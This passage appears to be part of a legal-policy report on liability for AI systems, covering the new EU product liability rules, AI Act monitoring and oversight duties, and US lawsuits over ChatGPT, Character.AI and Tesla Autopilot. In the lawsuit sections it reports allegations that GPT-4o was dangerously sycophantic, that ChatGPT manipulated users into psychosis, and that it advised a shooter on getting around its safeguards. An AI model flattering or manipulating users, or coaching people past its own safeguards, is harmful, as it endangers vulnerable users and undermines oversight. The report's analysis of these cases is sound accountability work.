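The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will replace the 1985 rules for products that companies first supply in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. Older products will stay under the 1985 rules. The directive makes manufacturers liable without fault, so a patient won't have to prove that the provider was careless or knew about the failure.

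Software counts as a product under the directive, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in it. For example, a company that sold a new medical transcription tool built on Whisper could not escape liability by blaming the free model.

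A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, loss of privacy or discrimination, so Jake Moffatt could not have used it to recover the price of his flight.

#### Warnings and updates

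Warnings offer limited protection from liability under the directive. A court must consider a product's labels and instructions when it judges whether the product is defective. But the recitals, which explain the legal text, state that liability "cannot be avoided simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A court must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including mistakes people make when they lose concentration. A provider that relies on tired users to follow an on-screen warning is therefore in a weak position.

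Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. The new directive removes this defence for software within their control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. It is liable if an update creates a defect, as one did in Waymo's school-bus case, or if it fails to supply an update the product needs to stay safe.

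The recitals discuss the rule on missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, and state that the directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates. The rule also matters less for a failure the tool had from the start, like the one on handwriting, because the defence about later defects never covered it. The rule is more useful when a product was safe at first and became unsafe, for instance because doctors adopted a new referral form that the tool misread.

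Knowledge still matters for another defence. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. The test doesn't depend on what the particular manufacturer knew, but once its engineers have measured the failure, the provider can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered it.

The directive also addresses providers' fear that a fix will be treated as an admission of fault. Releasing an update doesn't by itself mean that the earlier version was defective. A court may take a recall into account, but must not presume a defect because of it. The directive limits what a court may conclude from a repair, whereas the American rule keeps the repair out of evidence.

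If an update substantially modifies a product, the directive also treats the result as a new product from that date, with a new ten-year period for claims. Retraining might bring an old referral tool under the new rules if it changed the tool's performance in a way the provider's original risk assessment had not foreseen and increased a risk. This is a real possibility here because the retrained tool misses more in typed letters. An update that made the tool safer for every kind of letter would be less likely to count as a substantial modification.

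#### Easier proof

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, even if the provider has to compile it. For example, the provider might have to produce a table showing that the tool misses urgent cases 20 times as often in handwritten letters as in typed ones.

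The court must presume that the product is defective if the provider refuses to disclose evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The provider can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

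Two further rules limit what a provider can gain by moving responsibility to its customer. The provider can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient, so the liability cap in the hospital's contract would affect only the hospital. If a defect in the tool and a mistake by the hospital together cause an injury, the provider's liability to the patient isn't reduced, though the provider may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards.

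#### How far member states have got

The EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Several will probably miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. By late November, Slovakia had also finished, but Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania had not, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, as the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced. The German law will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas' *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

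In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but the courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could. Bulgaria's draft law would apply to products sold from 9 December even if parliament adopted it after that date. National laws will also differ slightly. For example, Finland won't allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, according to Reed Smith.

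The directive also leaves some harms uncovered, such as financial loss and discrimination. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the case for a renewed European approach with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Lawmakers disagree about bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

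### The AI Act's duties to monitor, correct and report

The Product Liability Directive determines who pays after an injury, but the AI Act can require a provider to act before anyone sues. Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce known risks, and three more articles apply once a system is in use.

Article 72 requires these providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. A provider that waited for complaints would probably not comply. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities. A provider that fails to take corrective action can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide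 turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents, including deaths or serious harm to health to which the system contributed indirectly. They generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, or ten if someone died. If the referral tool were a medical device, its provider would instead report most injuries under EU medical device law, to avoid reporting the same injury twice.

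These duties concern high-risk systems, so in practice they will matter from the postponed dates in 2027 and 2028. After that, they could also strengthen patients' claims. A court applying the Product Liability Directive would have to presume that a tool was defective if its provider had broken an AI Act safety requirement meant to prevent the patient's kind of injury.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

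American courts are deciding how product liability applies to AI systems that talk to people. In the best-known early case, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with the service's chatbots. She claimed that the service was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers.

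#### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability traditionally concerns physical goods, and courts have often refused to apply it to ideas. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue, including those for design defect, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

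Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. The judge declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Her case therefore never went to trial, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which doesn't bind other judges.

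An app's design is hard to separate from its ideas, because a chatbot's design shows mainly in what it writes. A missing age check is plainly a design choice. A tendency to agree with users is also a property of the model, but it harms people through words. European courts will face a similar problem. The EU's top court decided in 2021 that a newspaper's wrong advice about a home remedy did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive also excludes information. A chatbot company could compare its answers to the newspaper's advice. A victim could reply that the newspaper printed wrong advice once, whereas the chatbot's software produces bad advice repeatedly.

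Companies have also relied on Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects websites from liability for information provided by others. This defence applies poorly to chatbots because the company's own system writes the text. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots and that more than 20 lawsuits against OpenAI were pending in June.

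#### What OpenAI allegedly knew

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the state calls ChatGPT a dangerous product in its complaint and alleges that it played a part in mass shootings and users' suicides. The state's attorney general also wants to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. Company officers are generally liable only for wrongs in which they took part, so that claim is likely to depend on what Altman knew and decided.

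Families and users have made more specific allegations in California. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never ended the conversations. The plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits, filed that November, allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

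Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents people suing OpenAI, announced three more cases in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards are insufficient and that OpenAI designed it to maximise engagement. Two adults allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused their psychosis. The group's director accuses OpenAI of "knowingly subjecting real people to the risk" of harm. The group expects these cases to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

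If the Raines can prove their allegation about the flags, the court may have to decide whether a company knows what its software has detected. OpenAI could reply that an automatic score doesn't mean an employee understood that a child was in danger. But the company built a system to look for messages that suggested danger, so it plainly foresaw that people would write them. Detecting danger without acting on it could also support a claim about the product's design, because the detection needed for a safer response already existed.

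On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Adam Raine had died four months earlier, so this statement doesn't prove what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT. It is much stronger evidence of knowledge in a case about a later injury. He also died two weeks before the sycophantic update of late April 2025, so that update can't have contributed to his death, although the lawsuits challenge GPT-4o's design more generally.

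#### The company's defences

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It argues that he had been at risk for years, that he got around its safeguards and that he broke its terms, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company says it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real support.

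The argument about causes is serious, because suicide rarely has one cause and the families have to prove that ChatGPT's design contributed. The argument about terms of use seems weaker. Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, and any company that offers a free chatbot can foresee that teenagers will use it without asking their parents. The 100 referrals might show that a safeguard worked, or that the system detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation anyway. The notices that helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim would not be a defence to a claim that a safer design was available.

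Congress could settle some of these questions. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that, if enacted, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could help people who never used the system or agreed to its terms.

### How each response changes the provider's position

The table assumes that the provider knows about the failure and that someone later suffers an injury.

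| Response | Under US law | Under the EU's new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Prevents later injuries. A victim usually can't use it in federal court to prove that the earlier version was defective, but California allows this in strict liability claims. | Doesn't by itself show that the earlier version was defective. The provider is liable for any defect the update creates. |
| Escalation | Helps to show reasonable care if reviewers catch enough errors. The victim can still argue that a safer design was available. | Can make the whole system safer. If the tool is still defective, a hospital's mistake doesn't reduce what the provider owes the patient. |
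| Warning | Can answer a claim for failure to warn, but doesn't replace a reasonable safer design. It also proves that the provider knew. | A court considers it, but it can't make an otherwise defective product safe. |
| Inaction | Supports claims for negligence and failure to warn, and possibly punitive damages. | The provider is liable for the defect and can't claim that nobody could have discovered it. For a high-risk system, it may also break the AI Act. |

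## Who is responsible when a person reviewed or supervised

Suppose the referral tool marks a handwritten letter as routine, and the clinician who reviews the letter misses the dangerous symptom and agrees. The patient could blame the clinician, the hospital that organised the review or the provider that built the tool. Responsibility should depend on what each of them could have done to prevent the mistake.

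### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse a decision, and stop the system. The provider can build measures for this into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For instance, the referral tool's provider could add a button that reverses a sorting decision and tell the hospital how much time a clinician needs for each letter.

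The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work.

Article 26 covers deployers, in this case the hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think using the tool as instructed puts people at risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Both articles apply from the postponed dates in 2027 and 2028.

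The hospital would probably break Article 26 if it relied on someone without the competence or authority to oversee the referral tool, even if that person had looked at every letter. A clerk who can't judge medical urgency lacks the competence, and a clinician who needs a manager's permission to change a decision lacks the authority.

Neither article makes the reviewer personally responsible for the system. National law determines who compensates the patient. Employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. But a clinician also has a professional duty to the patient, and in some countries the patient can sue the clinician directly.

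#### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider through such a change of purpose, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The employer would then have to manage risks, test the system and write instructions, as well as supervise it.

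The hospital could become the provider by retraining the referral tool on its own letters, if the original provider had not planned for such a change and the change affected the tool's compliance with the Act. Adding a line to the system prompt is less likely to make the hospital the provider, but the Act doesn't draw a precise boundary. A deployer should therefore find out whether it would become the provider before it repairs a known failure itself.

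### When human involvement doesn't count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with tighter limits for health data. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

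In guidance adopted in 2018, EU data protection authorities cite an effect on access to health services as an example of a significant effect. They also warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement" to avoid the rule. Under the guidance, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

Nobody reads the typed letters that the referral tool marks routine, so those decisions are probably fully automated. The decision is still automated in practice if a clerk files each letter where the tool suggests. A clinician who reads a handwritten letter and decides where it goes has made the decision.

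Courts have ruled that a decision can count as automated even if a person formally reviewed or made it. In 2023 Uber told an appeal court in Amsterdam that its staff had reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The court found the staff's role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or how qualified they were. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The agency can therefore be responsible under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the lender's staff formally decide about the loan.

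The hospital could check its own records for signs that clinicians were reviewing in name only. About 180 urgent cases that the tool missed reach its clinicians each year, so clinicians who catch 80% of them should move about 144 letters a year to the urgent queue. If they moved only three, either the tool has improved enormously or nobody is really checking its decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

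In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person operating it can take the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators made serious mistakes and took much of the blame, although the panel's designers had given them misleading information.

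Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. They charged the driver with negligent homicide, and the driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment.

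This case only partly supports Elish. The driver could have braked and had a duty to watch the road, so some of the blame was fair. But people find it very hard to stay alert for hours while a machine drives, and Uber had chosen to rely on one person to do it.

Htin argues that a regulator who requires people to do something they can't reliably do is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". That overstates the problem under the AI Act, which places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual reviewer. Htin's proposal for negligence law is more persuasive. Under it, a deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the job around what people can do. Designing the job would include training the person on how the system fails.

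### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that they make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer objections to an algorithm by promising that a person will check it, which makes the people who built or bought the algorithm less accountable.

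The hospital's board could make this mistake if it refuses to buy a tool that misses urgent cases in 4% of handwritten letters, then changes its mind when a manager promises that clinicians will review the letters. Unless someone measures how many of the missed cases the clinicians catch, the promise makes the purchase easier to approve but doesn't show that patients are safe.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Under this process, the hospital would have to test clinicians on letters with known errors before using the tool.

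Weak oversight isn't always a reason to reject a system. In the lung pathology trial described earlier, readers caught few of the AI's errors but still made far more correct diagnoses with it than without it. An agency should therefore compare the whole process with the alternative. Green's criticism applies most strongly when the agency has no such comparison and offers the human check instead.

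### The case for a named decision-maker

The reply to Elish and Green is that removing the person could leave nobody to hold to account. A patient can ask a clinician to explain a decision and change it, and a professional regulator can investigate the clinician. If the hospital blamed every mistake on the tool, the patient would have to pursue a company they had never dealt with. A person named as responsible also has a reason to object before something goes wrong.

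Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager responsible for each main area of their business, and regulators can fine that manager personally for not taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. These managers control budgets and staff. By contrast, a clinician can overrule the tool on one letter but can't change which letters go to review, how many clinicians are on duty or whether the hospital keeps the tool. The hospital should therefore follow the banks' model and name the person who makes those choices as well as the one who reads the letter.

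### How potential jurors judge a reviewer

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to imagine they were jurors in a malpractice case. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and the patient had suffered serious harm. The researchers varied what an AI had found and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

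| What participants learned about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used none | 56% | 65% |
| It also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| It found the problem, but often raises false alarms | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist was blamed more for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right, by 17 points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong reduced blame by only six points and one point, and these differences could easily be due to chance. On average, then, using AI could increase a reviewer's blame.

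This gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong, which would defeat the purpose of having them check it. Telling jurors how often the AI raises false alarms helped, at least for the bleed. A hospital that keeps good records of the AI's errors can therefore protect its clinicians as well as its patients.

An earlier experiment also suggests that going along with AI can be safer for doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the AI's advice than for rejecting it when the AI had recommended standard care, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual treatment did not protect the doctor to a comparable degree.

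Participants in both experiments read short descriptions by themselves, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with one another. The participants also judged only the doctor, so the experiments can't show whether jurors would blame the doctor for something they would otherwise blame on the AI's provider.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In Benavides v. Tesla, a jury had to divide fault between a driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

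Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

The payments were divided very differently from the fault. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards against Tesla of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, together a third of the total compensation of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

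The verdict counts against a simple version of the moral crumple zone, in which the human takes all the blame. The jury assigned most of it to McGee, but he was speeding and not watching the road. It also held Tesla responsible for a design that made such inattention more dangerous. In 2023, other juries sided with Tesla in two California trials over Autopilot crashes.

The Benavides verdict could still change. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, listed the appeal as pending in the summer. The Chamber wants the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would create a duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys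 general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed. If the court doesn't reverse it, they want punitive damages limited to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI uses software to look for signs of planned violence in ChatGPT conversations, and people review the accounts it flags. In June 2025 the software flagged the account of a young woman in British Columbia. After human reviewers considered the account, OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting that she had opened a second account.

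The software had sent the right account to human reviewers eight months before the attack, so any failure at that stage lay in the standard the reviewers applied or in who had the final say.

#### The threshold and how it changed

Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling the police. O'Leary (2026) added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, the company would report the same account.

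OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) describes a further stage of investigation for the most serious cases, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts. The company still reports only risks that it judges imminent and credible, so whether it reports a case depends largely on how its reviewers interpret those words.

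O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter of 26 February, which probably puts it before the shooting. If so, the federal rule that excludes evidence of repairs made after an injury may not cover it. The timing also suggests that when an organisation discovers its threshold was too high, it should look again at the cases it has already closed. Diab writes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that OpenAI agreed to do this in March, after the shooting.

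#### The claims and OpenAI's defence

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, and 30 more people who were at the school sued in September. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. The newer complaints allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators.

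Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. The denial Bond quotes is about who made the decision and why, and doesn't settle whether the investigators had recommended a report. If they had and someone else overruled them, they were competent to review the case but lacked the authority to act on it. A record of who decided, and their reasons, would have left much less to dispute.

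British Columbia's government also sued in September. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Altman had earlier written to the community that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. His apology doesn't establish that the company had a legal duty.

In a motion that became public in December, OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

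These figures are evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards often worked. But they could also help the plaintiffs, because so many refusals to one person would have been useful to a reviewer. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT also advised her on getting around its safeguards.

OpenAI has separately argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). If the judge agrees, a Canadian court may decide what duty the company had.

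The plaintiffs will also have to show that a report would have made a difference. Diab points out that police already knew the shooter well. Officers had answered several mental health calls at her home and had seized guns there, but later returned them to their lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have added little, or it might have supplied the evidence of intent that the police lacked.

#### Whether review creates a duty

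In American law, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. Therapists are an exception because of Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). A patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable victim once they determine, or should determine, that a patient is seriously dangerous. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect people, and 17 that permit it.

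The comparison helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs in one respect, because OpenAI's reviewers, like a therapist, had information about a particular person that the public lacked. Lior adds that AI companies have weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists, so warning the police conflicts less with their other obligations.

But a reviewer who reads a few conversations has no therapeutic relationship with the user and usually no training in predicting violence, which even therapists do badly. The user may also not have named a target. The plaintiffs' case will be stronger if the conversations pointed to a particular school or group of people.

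The plaintiffs could instead argue that OpenAI took on a duty when it began reviewing accounts for violence. American courts can hold someone liable for carelessly doing a task they volunteered to do to protect others, but usually only if the carelessness increased the danger or someone relied on the protection. OpenAI could reply that the people of Tumbler Ridge didn't know about its reviews and were no worse off than if it had never reviewed any accounts.

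A broad duty would also produce many false reports. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users and one in a million of them, or 500 people, is planning an attack. If the company correctly reported 80% of them and wrongly reported one in 100,000 of everyone else, the police would receive 400 justified reports and about 5,000 mistaken ones. Diab expects that a legal duty would push companies to report too much, which would burden the police and discourage people from discussing their troubles with a chatbot. He prefers voluntary standards that companies, governments and health professionals write together.

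#### Whether a duty would discourage review

If a company acquired a duty only by reviewing an account, it could avoid the duty by not reviewing it. The hospital's clinicians overlook 36 of the 180 missed urgent cases that reach them. If a court made the hospital pay $5,000 for each case that a clinician had read and still missed, but nothing for unread cases, the hospital would owe $180,000. If it stopped reviewing cases, it would owe nothing, but all 180 patients would suffer.

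If the court also counted cases that the hospital should have known about, stopping the reviews would cost it $900,000. Lior expects courts to take this approach and reject wilful blindness, now that companies have clear evidence of serious harm.

In another article, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), Lior proposes a narrow duty that would apply only after software has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case. This would limit the number of reports, but it would again give companies an incentive not to review flagged cases. Lior also discusses a lawsuit against Google over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, whose account Google's systems allegedly flagged 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. If nobody at Google reviewed those flags, the proposed duty would not have applied to them.

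This problem arose in American law in 1995, when a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it screened messages. Another court had earlier cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not screen them. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which removed the penalty for screening but also protected companies that screened little.

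The EU's Digital Services Act requires online hosting services to tell the police when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life, but it doesn't require them to monitor everything their users post. A service doesn't lose its legal protection by investigating in good faith. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled.

Lawmakers could require companies to review serious flags and state clearly how to meet that duty. California does something similar for therapists, who meet their duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. A chatbot company might have to send serious cases to trained reviewers within a fixed time, record who decided and why, and report any cases that met a published standard. If it did all this carefully, it would not be liable for a wrong prediction.
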